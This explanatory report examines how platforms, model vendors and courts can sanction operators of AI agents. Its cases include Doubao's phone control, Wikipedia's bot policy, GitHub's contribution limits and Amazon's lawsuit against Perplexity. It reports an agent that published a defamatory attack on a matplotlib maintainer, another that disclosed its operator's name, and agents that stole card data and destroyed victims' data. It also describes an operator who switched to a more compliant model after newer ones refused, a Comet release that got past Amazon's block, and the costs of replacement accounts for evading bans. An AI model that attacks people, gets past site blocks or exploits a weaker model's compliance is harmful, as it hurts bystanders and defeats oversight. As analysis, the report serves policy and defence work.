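The effect on the Chinese company ByteDance was stronger. Its Doubao assistant can operate a phone by reading the screen and imitating taps and swipes, so it can use apps that have no special connection for agents. ByteDance released a preview on 1 December 2025, on a phone made with Nubia, a brand linked to the manufacturer ZTE.

The next day, WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, logged out some users after Doubao had operated it, according to 符 (2026) in *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀*, a later account on a Chinese finance site. WeChat said it had taken no special action and that its existing security checks might have been responsible. On 3 December, Doubao removed its ability to operate WeChat. Users also reported login problems and human-verification checks in the shopping app Taobao. On 5 December, Doubao announced limits on its use in financial apps,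 games and apps that reward users for activity.

*第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026), from the technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), confirms the login problems and the cutbacks. WeChat's software may simply have reacted to unusual behaviour, as the company suggested. Even so, the security checks led to changes in the product within days, because buyers risked losing access to apps they used all the time.

ByteDance launched a consumer version of Doubao Phone Assistant on 14 September 2026, with phone control still in beta, according to TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026). It introduced a protocol, SAEP, through which app makers could allow or refuse automated operation. For the first 30 days, Doubao would operate other companies' apps only if those companies agreed. After that, it would gradually start operating apps that had not refused, depending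 on their risk. When the phone went on sale on 16 September, a hands-on test by the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, *豆包手机二代”落地* (2026), found that Doubao could not post, order food or shop inside WeChat, Meituan or Taobao.

By the end of the 30 days, 155 apps had refused. 澎湃新闻's *豆包手机助手：主动对银行、支付等金融类应用限制相关的操作能力* (2026), a report from the news site The Paper, counted 66 apps linked to Tencent, 23 to Alibaba, 14 to Kuaishou and 11 to Meituan. Several banks refused too, and their concerns resembled those of the American banks. They worried that the assistant might capture private messages or security codes on the screen, that a mistaken transfer would be hard to reverse, and that nobody had settled how to divide the loss among the bank, the user, the AI company and the phone maker.

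A week later, Doubao itself restricted all banking, payment and lending apps, without waiting for each one to refuse. *豆包手机“拒绝清单”增至166款* (2026), from the technology desk of the broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网科技), reported 166 entries on the phone's "refusal list" on 22 October, including the ride-hailing app Didi.

People can still open all these apps by hand, but they have lost the automation they paid for. 罗 (2026) reports in *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单，腾讯阿里快手美团关联生态应用榜上有名* that some buyers complained. The sanction also affected ByteDance. In *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手*, the news outlet Jiemian (界面新闻) describes automatic operation across apps as the phone's main selling point. It expects continued refusals to push Doubao towards connections that app makers have approved.

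The companies may have refused for competitive as well as security reasons. Tencent and Alibaba are developing their own agents, and the AI companies behind DeepSeek and Kimi also refused. If Doubao chooses the shop and places the order, Taobao may still make the sale, but it loses the chance to show the customer its own recommendations.

The app makers had advantages that the kettle shop lacks. Doubao ran on two known phone models, its provider, ByteDance, was a large company they could contact, and a few firms controlled many of the apps that buyers wanted. ByteDance also agreed to enforce the list inside Doubao, so the apps did not have to detect every visit. An operator who runs open-source agent software at home has made no such agreement, so the shop itself would have to detect the agent.

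## Whom does a platform's account ban reach?

An account ban affects whoever has something to lose in the account. When an agent logs in as a shopper, the ban affects the shopper, even if a mistake by the agent provider's software led to it. An operator who opened the account only for the agent may be able to replace it in a few minutes for a few cents.

### What a ban takes away

A ban ends access. Depending on the platform's terms, the account holder may also lose her history there, such as old orders and messages, along with her reputation and any stored value, such as a gift-card balance. These three invented cases show how much the loss varies:

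| Whose account it is | Example | What a ban costs |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | A shopper with eight years of orders and $60 in gift cards lets an agent log in as her | She can't shop there by hand either, and may lose her receipts and the $60 |
| The operator's | A hobbyist's agent answers buyers through his seller account, which has 400 good ratings | He loses the ratings, and probably many future sales |
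| The agent's alone | An operator opens an account with a new email address for the agent | An empty account |

The agent provider loses very little in the first case, since one customer can no longer use its product at one shop. The provider would probably notice only if the shop banned many of the provider's customers and they complained.

Anyone who plans to misuse an agent will choose the third arrangement. Bans therefore tend to hurt honest people more, who use accounts they care about.

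### When does it pay to come back?

An operator who loses one account can try to open another. In a simple model, he returns if:

```
gain per day × expected days before the next ban
    > cost of a new account + reputation lost
```

When a banned person decides whether to return, the standing he would have to build on a new account matters, because he would lose it at the next ban. The old account's reputation doesn't affect the decision, since it is gone whether he returns or not.

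Suppose an operator earns $2 a day from advertising spam and expects the platform to catch him after five days. Returning brings in $10. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Type of account | Cost of a new one | Reputation lost | Does he return? | Days needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway | $0.50 | $0 | Yes | A quarter of a day |
| Verified identity, borrowed from someone else | $30 | $0 | No | 15 |
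| Deposit that the platform keeps after a ban | $50 | $0 | No | 25 |
| Posting rights only after months of good work | $0.50 | $200 | No | About 100 |

To deter the user of a throwaway account through detection alone, the platform would have to catch him within six hours on average. The deposit deters him even if detection is slow, but only because the platform keeps the money. If the platform refunded it, he would lose only the use of $50 for five days.

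An operator who makes $30 a day expects to earn $150 before the next ban. He would return in the first three cases and give up in the fourth.

The $30 in the second row is the price of a second identity. His first verified account cost him almost nothing because he already had a passport, but the platform can refuse that passport after the ban. A personhood credential that gives each platform a lasting code would similarly let the platform refuse him after a ban.

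The model assumes that the operator wants money and runs one account at a time. Someone who opens two hundred accounts at once can use the next one without waiting for a ban. An operator who runs an agent out of curiosity may not consider the cost.

### What a replacement account costs

Many platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account. Vendors with banks of SIM cards sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks their prices for more than 500 platforms, in every country. Its researchers identified 17 vendors, focused on the ten with the most web traffic, and use prices from four at a time to calculate the index.

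The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

| Country | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta, Grindr and Shopify | $0.08 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X and Instagram | $0.10 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
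| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |

The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index website lists a typical price of around 50 cents, the same as for the invented throwaway account. At the average price for Amazon, codes for two hundred accounts would cost $24.

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. Even at the average Japanese price, the hypothetical spammer would earn his money back in two and a half days. He would rarely need to pay that much, because a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about American elections without most readers noticing where it was registered. But WhatsApp and Telegram accounts display a phone number, so a buyer who wants to pass as a local has to pay the local price.

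These prices are for a code, which does not always produce a working account. The researchers successfully verified American Facebook accounts 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% of the time with another. If a buyer has to pay for failures too, a 21% success rate means each working account costs nearly five times the price of a code. Much of the difference came from the type of SIM, because platforms can now recognise many virtual numbers. The buyer may also need an IP address that the platform has not already blocked.

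Accounts that have passed stricter checks are also for sale. *SecuritySnack*, published by DomainTools, a company that sells security data, describes a Chinese-language shop offering TikTok accounts that had cleared China's real-name registration. Another seller listed Google Ads agency accounts for £5 to €300. These are advertisements, and some of the sellers may be cheating their customers, but they suggest that identity checks raise the price of a replacement account without preventing people from buying one.

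### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a pull request (a proposed code change) with a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. The project's volunteer maintainers decide whether to accept such proposals. The task was labelled "Good first issue", which projects use for work that suits newcomers.

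Willison recounts that Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, closed the clearly AI-generated pull request. The account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. According to the AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun*, the post accused Shambaugh of bias and "gatekeeping" and made claims he disputed.

The agent used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program. Its operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*. Shambaugh's response, which the AI Incident Database republished as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), quotes the operator at length.

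The operator called the project a social experiment. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, and it switched between models from several vendors, so no single vendor saw everything it did. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually told it to answer them itself. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the first complaints, the operator told the agent "you should act more professional".

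Nobody can check this story, because the operator is anonymous and released no logs. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The agent's activity over 59 hours, including long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have written, supports the first explanation.

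The agent kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh then asked the operator to shut it down and asked GitHub to leave the account in place as a public record. The account went inactive soon afterwards. Shambaugh mentions no ban, and a late post by the agent, subtitled "Before The Lights Go Out", suggests the operator switched it off.

The operator's name never became public. Shambaugh found clues to the person's location but kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. The AI Incident Database lists both the operator and the underlying model as unidentified.

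As far as is known, the operator lost the use of one agent's accounts and faced criticism under a pseudonym. Shambaugh had to defend his reputation under his own name, and wrote four posts about the affair. If GitHub had banned the account on the first day, the ban would have stopped the agent's comments there and might have taken down its blog, which the agent published through GitHub's tools. But the operator could have started again with a new email address. If GitHub had also deleted the account, Shambaugh would have lost much of his evidence.

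### Wikipedia puts the operator's own account at risk

Wikipedia had rules for automated editing long before language models could write articles. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, an operator must get approval before a bot starts work:

1. The operator describes the task in a public request. Operators should be editors in good standing, with experience of that kind of task.
2. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of volunteers, usually allows a short trial.
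3. The operator checks the trial edits and repairs any mistakes.
4. If the group approves the task, the bot runs from a separate account. That account's page must prominently identify the operator's own account.

On Wikipedia, any administrator can block an unapproved bot without warning. Misusing a bot can also lead to sanctions against its operator, because the bot policy treats the bot as another account of the same person. The banning policy likewise defines a ban as a formal prohibition on an editor, and opening a new account does not lift it.

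The operator does not have to give a legal name. The sanction works because an experienced editor risks losing an account with years of contributions, similar to the case in the last row of the invented table. However, it depends on the operator applying for approval.

The operator of TomWikiAssist did not apply. In early March 2026, this agent created several articles, including some on AI safety. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers flagged its writing as AI-generated on 6 March. The account then identified itself as an agent built on Anthropic's Claude and OpenClaw, and an administrator blocked it.

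TomWikiAssist's *The Interrogation* (2026), a post on the agent's blog, calls the block fair. According to the post, the operator set a general direction, did not review the edits, and learned of them when the editors did. If that is accurate, the person Wikipedia would have held responsible knew little about what the agent was doing.

The agent had also given its operator's full name without being asked. Wikipedia forbids editors to reveal each other's identities, so the volunteers had to decide whether they could use the name. They also could not be sure the name was right, because a language model can invent one. It was apparently correct, since Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* reports that Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of a Silicon Valley company, spoke to the journalism site Nieman Lab as the agent's operator and said he did not see the big deal.

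Unlike the matplotlib operator, Jacobs faced public criticism under his own name. The block itself seems to have done him little harm, and the agent kept posting on its blog and on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents.

Editors also tried to stop the agent directly by posting a string of characters meant to trigger Claude's safety features, and the agent went silent. A second attempt failed, apparently because the operator had changed the software in between. One editor found evidence of the change in public code.

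On 19 March, editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It connected through residential proxies and ignored warnings. It stopped editing and an administrator blocked it, but The Wikipedian does not name an operator. Such a block can protect articles from one account without deterring anyone from opening another.

TomWikiAssist probably could not have gained approval for its work in any case. The bot policy generally rejects unsupervised edits that need human judgement, even spelling corrections. Later in March, editors also adopted a broader rule against AI-generated text, according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Wikipedia still accepts disclosed and approved bots, as Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, noted in October.

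### GitHub holds the owner responsible without asking for a name

GitHub's *Terms of Service*, in force since 27 April 2026, allow automated accounts without prior approval. A person must create the account, accept the terms and provide a valid email address. Each person may have one free personal account and one free "machine account" for automated tasks. Several people can direct a machine account, but its owner is "ultimately responsible" for what it does.

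GitHub doesn't require a real name for a free account, so it may know the responsible party only by an email address. An operator could follow all these rules and remain as anonymous as the operator of MJ Rathbun. The limit of one machine account also has little effect unless GitHub can tell that two email addresses belong to the same person. Paid accounts give GitHub more identifying information because they require billing details.

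In February 2026, GitHub began letting each project's maintainers turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, who already have permission to change the project (Visual Studio Magazine, *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues*, 2026). In late June, GitHub added a similar restriction for issues, which are bug reports and requests.

GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) describes a third, less drastic control, a cap that a project can set on how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once. Someone who reaches the cap has to close one, or wait for a maintainer to accept one, before opening another. Drafts do not count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. According to GitHub, an AI agent's pull requests count towards its user's limit.

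The cap on open pull requests reduces what an operator can gain from each account. With a cap of two, an account can have only two pull requests waiting for review, however fast the agent writes code. But fifty accounts could have a hundred waiting, so the cap works only if new accounts take money or effort to get. It also would not have prevented the attack on Shambaugh, which followed a single pull request.

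### What these rules cost honest newcomers

A collaborators-only rule keeps out every unknown person as well as careless agents. Someone who finds a serious bug may have no way to report it on the project's GitHub page. Newcomers also lose a common way to become collaborators, which is to make small improvements until the maintainers trust them.

For a busy project, a cap on each contributor's open pull requests looks like a better first step than shutting out all strangers. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* argues that a cap makes contributors choose which of their changes most deserve a review. Under a cap of two, a newcomer with three good fixes can still submit the third later, although she might wait weeks if the maintainers are slow.

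Newcomers to Wikipedia must gain experience as editors before they can get approval to run a bot. That seems reasonable, because a bot can damage many pages before anyone notices. People who edit by hand need no approval, but they may still suffer if volunteers become quicker to suspect new accounts.

Wikipedia's moderation was already under strain before AI agents arrived. In Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* (2026), the researcher Ryan McGrady reports that he analyzed two decades of moderation records and found changes that appear to put article quality first while making it harder to recruit and keep volunteers. The English Wikipedia has just over 800 administrators, down from almost 1,800 in 2011, while the number of regular contributors has stayed near 40,000. Since administrators are drawn from contributors, rules that drive away newcomers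 could eventually leave fewer administrators to deal with agents.

Neither GitHub nor Wikipedia asks newcomers for a deposit. If a platform required a $50 deposit and kept it when it banned an account, an honest person with a 1% chance of being banned by mistake would lose 50 cents on average, while a spammer would lose the full $50 almost every time. But the honest person would need $50 to spare and a way to pay it, which would exclude many students and people in poorer countries. The platform could reduce this burden by returning the deposit after a few accepted contributions, though a patient spammer could make those too.

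Mandatory identity checks would cost most people less money but could put some people in danger. McGrady notes that Wikipedia volunteers outside the United States have been arrested and imprisoned. An editor in a country where this happens may be willing to contribute only if nobody, including Wikipedia, can connect the account to her name.

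## Can the model vendor cut off an operator whose agent misbehaves?

A model vendor can close the account through which an agent uses its model. The agent then stops working on every website at once, unless its operator has another account or another model ready. OpenAI and Anthropic both ban accounts for misuse. A website with a complaint about an agent has to find out whose model the agent uses before it can ask the vendor to act.

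### From the shop's log to the vendor's customer

Suppose an agent tries one stolen card after another at the kettle shop. Four things have to happen before the vendor can cut off the operator:

1. The shop notices the attempts and keeps a record of them.
2. It works out which vendor's model the agent used.
3. It reports the agent to someone at the vendor who can act.
4. The vendor finds the account behind the visit and closes it.

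Even the first step, noticing that an agent has misbehaved, can fail. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests and that two of the organisations told Anthropic they had not noticed.

A shop that notices a misbehaving agent may learn only its product name. HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, describes an agent that made two purchase attempts through one retail account over two days. It tried to add eleven different credit cards and tried six times to complete a payment. HUMAN recognised it as Perplexity's Comet. The retailer could therefore contact Perplexity, the agent provider, but would not know from the product name which vendor's model the agent was running.

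It is also unclear where a shop should send a report. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's leads come from its own detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. The page does not list complaints from websites, though a large platform might count as an intelligence partner. Anthropic also reports on complaint handling under the EU's Digital Services Act, but only for certain features of Claude.ai. Those reports probably do not cover a start-up's shopping agent that runs on Claude.

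The vendor can match a report to a customer more easily when the same text appears in both the report and the vendor's own records. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the matching text was an email address that someone had used to register a ChatGPT account and, reportedly, to send phishing messages. In OpenAI's *Operation “Helgoland Bite”* (2025), investigators found text from banned accounts in a Telegram channel with 1,755 subscribers and on an X account with more than 27,000 followers.

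The kettle shop could try this with an order number. An agent's software usually passes the confirmation page to the model, so the number should appear in the vendor's record of the conversation. But this works only if the vendor has kept the text and is willing to search its customers' conversations. A declined card produces no order number, so the shop would need to give the vendor something else to search for.

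### What a signature or session identifier would add

A Web Bot Auth signature would usually let the shop identify the agent provider. For ChatGPT, the provider is also the model vendor. If a start-up's agent runs on Claude, the shop still has to ask the start-up which model the agent used.

A signature is also better evidence than a log entry, which the shop could invent. The shop cannot forge OpenAI's signature, and OpenAI can check that its own key signed the request. But the signature Willison logged did not cover the submitted data, and a signature like that could show only that ChatGPT used the payment form, not which card number it entered.

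OpenAI could trace a signature's nonce (its single-use value) from the shop's log to a customer if it recorded which session produced each nonce. Web Bot Auth does not require this record, so a provider may not keep one.

A session identifier would make the search simpler. The agent's software would choose a random code at the start of a task, then send it to the shop with every request and to the model vendor with every call to the model. The logs might then contain these invented entries:

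| Log | Time | Session | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 10:41:07 | 8f3c-02 | Third card declined |
| Model vendor | 10:41:05 | 8f3c-02 | Call from account 7205 |

The shop reports the code, and the vendor uses it to find account 7205 without giving the shop the customer's name. Each task gets a new code, so shops can't use the codes to track one person. The instance IDs that Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed could serve as these codes. But a thief who runs his own agent controls the software that sends the codes, so he could leave them out or send different ones to the shop and the vendor.

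The vendor still has to decide whom to ban. If account 7205 belongs to the hobbyist who runs his own agent, closing it stops that agent. If it belongs to an agent provider with 50,000 customers, closing it cuts off all of them because of one. The vendor would do better to send the code to the provider, which can close that one customer's account. The provider may not want to lose a paying customer, but it depends on the vendor's model, which gives the vendor some leverage.

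### Bans that start with the vendor's own evidence

Vendors can act without a complaint when they find misuse in their own records. Anthropic analysed 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail for a thorough study. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Neither figure shows how much misuse the companies miss.

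A vendor can learn far more about an operator than a platform can. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes banning two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One cluster wrote posts in which supposed Americans blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. The account holders also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social media platforms.

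On X, these posts came from accounts posing as ordinary people. OpenAI could also see that the prompts were in Simplified Chinese and that the account holders had asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports. It concluded that they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. It could not establish which institution the operators of the second cluster belonged to.

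The bans seem unlikely to have hindered these operators much. OpenAI does not allow access from China, so the operators had already used VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from elsewhere. In one of their work reports, they recommended keeping backup accounts on Facebook, which suggests they expected to lose some.

The account behind a misbehaving agent sometimes belongs to a victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They stole a company's API keys for AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A platform that traced those attacks through the vendor would have reached the company whose key was stolen. The vendor can stop the thief by cancelling the key, without punishing the victim by banning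 the whole account.

Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case it describes. But the cases are self-reported and Anthropic chose them for being notable, so they are weak evidence of how often bans succeed.

Whether a banned operator returns, and how much effort or money that takes, depends on the same things as for a platform account, but the operator can also switch to another vendor. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a likely Russian influence operation had come back. The operation used ChatGPT to write video prompts that appeared to be for other companies' models, so losing ChatGPT would have disrupted only one part of its work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that attackers may use different models at different stages.

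### Identity checks on customers

A ban is harder to evade if the vendor can recognise the same person when they open another account. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify a government-issued ID, through a process called Verified Organization, before they could use some of its models through the API. One ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, so a banned operator would need to borrow or buy another ID.

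A payment card is weaker evidence because it may be stolen. Recorded Future's *The $0 Transaction That Signaled a Nation-State Cyberattack* describes a card that someone tested four times at a merchant abused by a card-testing service. The company's analysts thought the fraud was almost certainly meant to pay for illicit access to an AI platform. The timing suggested a connection to an espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed, but the analysts could not definitively link the two.

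Even a strict ID check does not stop someone who steals a working API key, because the thief uses it under the owner's verified identity. Spending limits and alerts about unusual use would probably help more, because they can reveal a change in behaviour after the theft.

### Google suspends OpenClaw users

In February 2026, Google suspended customers who ran OpenClaw, the free agent software behind MJ Rathbun, for violating its terms of service, according to Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules* (2026). These customers had done no reported harm to any website. OpenClaw needs a language model, and many of them had signed in through Antigravity, Google's coding product, to use Gemini at a subsidised price.

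Google said extra use through tools such as OpenClaw had overwhelmed the system for other Antigravity customers, according to VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage*. Google did not need a report from a platform, because the disputed conduct took place on its own systems and under its customers' accounts.

Reports of blocked accounts began around 12 to 14 February. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes subscribers on a $250-a-month plan who were notified that Google had disabled the service without a warning email, a grace period or an obvious way to appeal. In a post on Google's developer forum, *[Urgent] Mass 403 ToS Bans on Gemini API/Antigravity* (2026), a user asked why Google had banned people for using certain programs without first saying which ones it allowed. The user suspected that Google had recognised the software by its user-agent string or another technical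 trace. If Google did use the user-agent string, customers whose software identified itself honestly were easier to ban.

Some users said they had also lost their wider Google accounts. OECD's *Google Restricts and Suspends AI Ultra and Antigravity Users* (2026) repeats this, but it is an AI-written summary and adds little to the users' own statements. The blogger DeepakNess (2026) points to one person who said he had connected only his Gmail to OpenClaw and had not used Antigravity with it. Someone in that position would lose far more from the ban than access to a model, since many people use Gmail to recover their other accounts.

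On 27 February, Google announced that it was restoring the restricted accounts, according to DeepakNess. A subscriber cut off on the 12th would have lost about half a month of the subscription, worth roughly $130, and any work that depended on the agent. DeepakNess adds that Anthropic had also banned users and then reversed the decision.

PiunikaWeb reports that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, responded to the suspensions by saying he would remove support for Antigravity. OpenClaw's users could still connect it to other models, as the operator of MJ Rathbun did. The ban therefore most hurt people who had paid for a year of Google's service or kept their email there, and least hurt those who had always used several vendors.

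### Open-weight models and the attack on 27 companies

Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run a copy. If an operator runs the copy on his own computer, the company that trained the model has no account to close, no record of what the agent did and no way to take the copy back. OpenAI did not know why the operators in its June report chose American models, and noted that China's "cyber special operations" emphasise Chinese open-weight models run locally. A ban could push such operators towards locally run models, which vendors cannot switch off.

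Open-source agent software does not necessarily use an open-weight model. In September 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that publishes security guidance, summarised a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly breached at least 27 organisations. The operator paid for every model through an account, so a vendor could have intervened.

*AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes the campaign in detail. Sela works for Gambit, the security company that discovered it.

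| Open-source program | Its job | Model it used |
|---|---|---|
| Strix | Finding weaknesses | GLM 5.2, later DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Cairn | Carrying out attacks | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| Hermes | Directing the campaign | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 |

The operator reached all these models through OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many vendors' models through one account. In the four weeks to 25 August, that account spent $7,005.71, and the agents then ran for three more weeks at about twice the daily volume. Evidently nobody cut off the operator's access long enough to stop the campaign.

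A vendor has more trouble cutting off an operator who buys access through a reseller. If Anthropic had noticed the attacks, it would probably have seen only OpenRouter listed as the customer, and it would have needed OpenRouter's help to stop this operator without cutting off OpenRouter's other users. OpenRouter could have closed the account itself. But DeepSeek and Z.ai, which makes GLM, release many of their models as open weights, so the operator could probably have rented similar models from another company. Strix had already changed models during the campaign.

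Sela also mentions that newer models refused Hermes's requests, so the operator used Opus 4.6 instead. A refusal does not depend on knowing who the operator is, so it works against a new account as well as an old one. In this case, though, an older and more compliant model was still on sale.

Gambit learned which models the agents used by recovering the operator's staging server, which held logs and stolen data. The victims' own logs would not have revealed this. The operator wrote short instructions in Chinese, but Gambit did not tie the campaign to any named group or country (Constantin, 2026, *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan*).

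The known harm fell on people other than the operator, who took more than 600,000 card records from two companies. Of those records, 79% belonged to American cardholders. The agents' clean-up routines also destroyed some victims' data. Gambit and its partners worked to take down the operator's servers, but according to InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026), Cloudflare said the operator kept setting up new ones.

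In November, someone used Strix and OpenRouter again, this time against 26 affiliate and payment companies. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Payment Cards From Three Payment Processors* that 24 of the scans cost $75.77 in model fees. The operator told the agent that it was doing an "authorized security assessment". Real security testers use the same tool and give the same instruction, so a vendor that banned everyone running Strix would cut off many harmless customers, as Google did with OpenClaw.

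Whether anyone can cut off an operator depends on how he gets the model:

| Source of the model | Account to close | Who can see the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor directly | The operator's account with the vendor | The vendor |
| A reseller | The operator's account with the reseller | Usually the reseller and the company running the model |
| Open weights on a rented machine | The operator's account with the hosting company | Normally only the operator |
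| Open weights on his own computer | None | Only the operator |

The largest open-weight models need expensive data-centre chips, so many operators will rent a machine or pay a company that already runs the model. A company that rents out machines can switch one off within minutes, but it does not normally inspect what its customers run. It would have to rely on a complaint from the kettle shop, but if the agent visited through a residential proxy, the shop's log would contain a household's IP address instead of the hosting company's.

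## Can a platform take the maker of an agent to court?

A platform can sue an agent provider, as Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. American hacking law has not helped Amazon much so far. In August 2026, a federal appeals court concluded that when Perplexity's agent shops on Amazon, the customer, not Perplexity, is probably the one who accesses Amazon's computers in the legal sense. The ruling left other claims open, including those based on Amazon's terms.

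### The block that lasted less than a day

The dispute is older than Comet, Perplexity's browser. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing Amazon orders for its subscribers through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Amazon's lawyer wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) that Perplexity had agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of Amazon's shop until the two companies settled on terms.

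Comet came out on 9 July 2025. Its built-in agent, the Assistant, can shop in the Amazon account that the customer is logged in to. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* takes most of the following dates from Amazon's complaint, so this is largely one side's account:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 August | Amazon tells Perplexity's chief business officer that agents must identify themselves and that Comet's agent may not enter the shop. He denies that Comet is "agentic" |
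| 19 August | Amazon blocks the agent from customers' accounts |
| 20 August | Perplexity releases a new version of Comet that gets past the block |
| 12 and 29 September | Amazon complains to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas |
| 2 October | Perplexity makes Comet free for everyone |
| 31 October | Amazon sends Kaba's letter, with a deadline of 3 November |
| 4 November | Amazon sues in a federal court in San Francisco |

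Comet sent the same user-agent string as Chrome, so Amazon's engineers had to identify the agent by its browser fingerprint. Amazon says Srinivas did not deny that the agent was accessing its site without identifying itself. Perplexity called the lawsuit bullying and said Comet stores customers' passwords only on their own devices.

Amazon asked for damages and an order keeping Perplexity's agents out. It also wanted Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained and to list every Amazon account that Comet had entered.

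### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main American federal law against hacking. It is a criminal law, but it also lets victims sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a note from a law firm, lists what a victim has to prove. The defendant must have:

1. intentionally accessed a computer
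2. without authorisation, or beyond what the authorisation allowed
3. and so obtained information
4. from a "protected computer", which includes practically any computer connected to the internet
5. causing losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

If someone guesses the password to the kettle shop's office computer and copies the customer list, the first four points are easy to prove. The shop then has to add up its losses from the break-in, which can include the cost of the time staff spend investigating. Amazon met the requirement this way, putting its losses at well over $260,000 in its complaint. A small shop owner who spends a weekend trying to block an agent might not reach $5,000.

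The CFAA is much less useful for pages that anyone can open. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that copying public pages is not access "without authorization". A kettle shop is therefore unlikely to succeed under the CFAA against an agent that only compares prices. Amazon's case, by contrast, concerned the part of its shop that requires a customer's password.

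Amazon also sued under a similar California law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. It covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else to.

### The district court puts Amazon's refusal first

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. According to PPC Land (2026), she found that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. She thought Amazon was likely to win because a customer's permission could not replace Amazon's.

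On Chesney's reading, customers' permission let Perplexity use their Amazon accounts, but Amazon could still tell it to leave, and had done so several times. Similarly, a shopper can lend a friend her loyalty card, but the shop's owner can still tell him to leave.

The order barred Perplexity from using Comet's agents in password-protected parts of Amazon, and required it to destroy customer data it had obtained that way. Perplexity argued that it would lose its lead in AI-assisted shopping. Chesney replied that Comet could still use the rest of the web. Perplexity also wanted Amazon to put up a $1 billion bond to compensate it if the order later proved wrong, but Chesney required no bond.

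Perplexity never had to comply with the order. Chesney delayed it for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and on 17 March the Ninth Circuit paused it during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### The appeals court says the customer enters

Three Ninth Circuit judges cancelled the injunction on 4 August 2026. JOLT Digest, from Harvard's law and technology journal, points out that the two courts relied on different parts of the Act. Chesney's ruling was based on authorisation. The appeals court ruled on the earlier question of access, so it did not have to decide whether Amazon's refusal outweighed the customer's permission.

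The judges began with how the Assistant works. If a customer asks for a kettle:

1. Comet, running on her computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back an instruction, such as to open a particular product.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in Comet, and her computer sends Amazon the next request.

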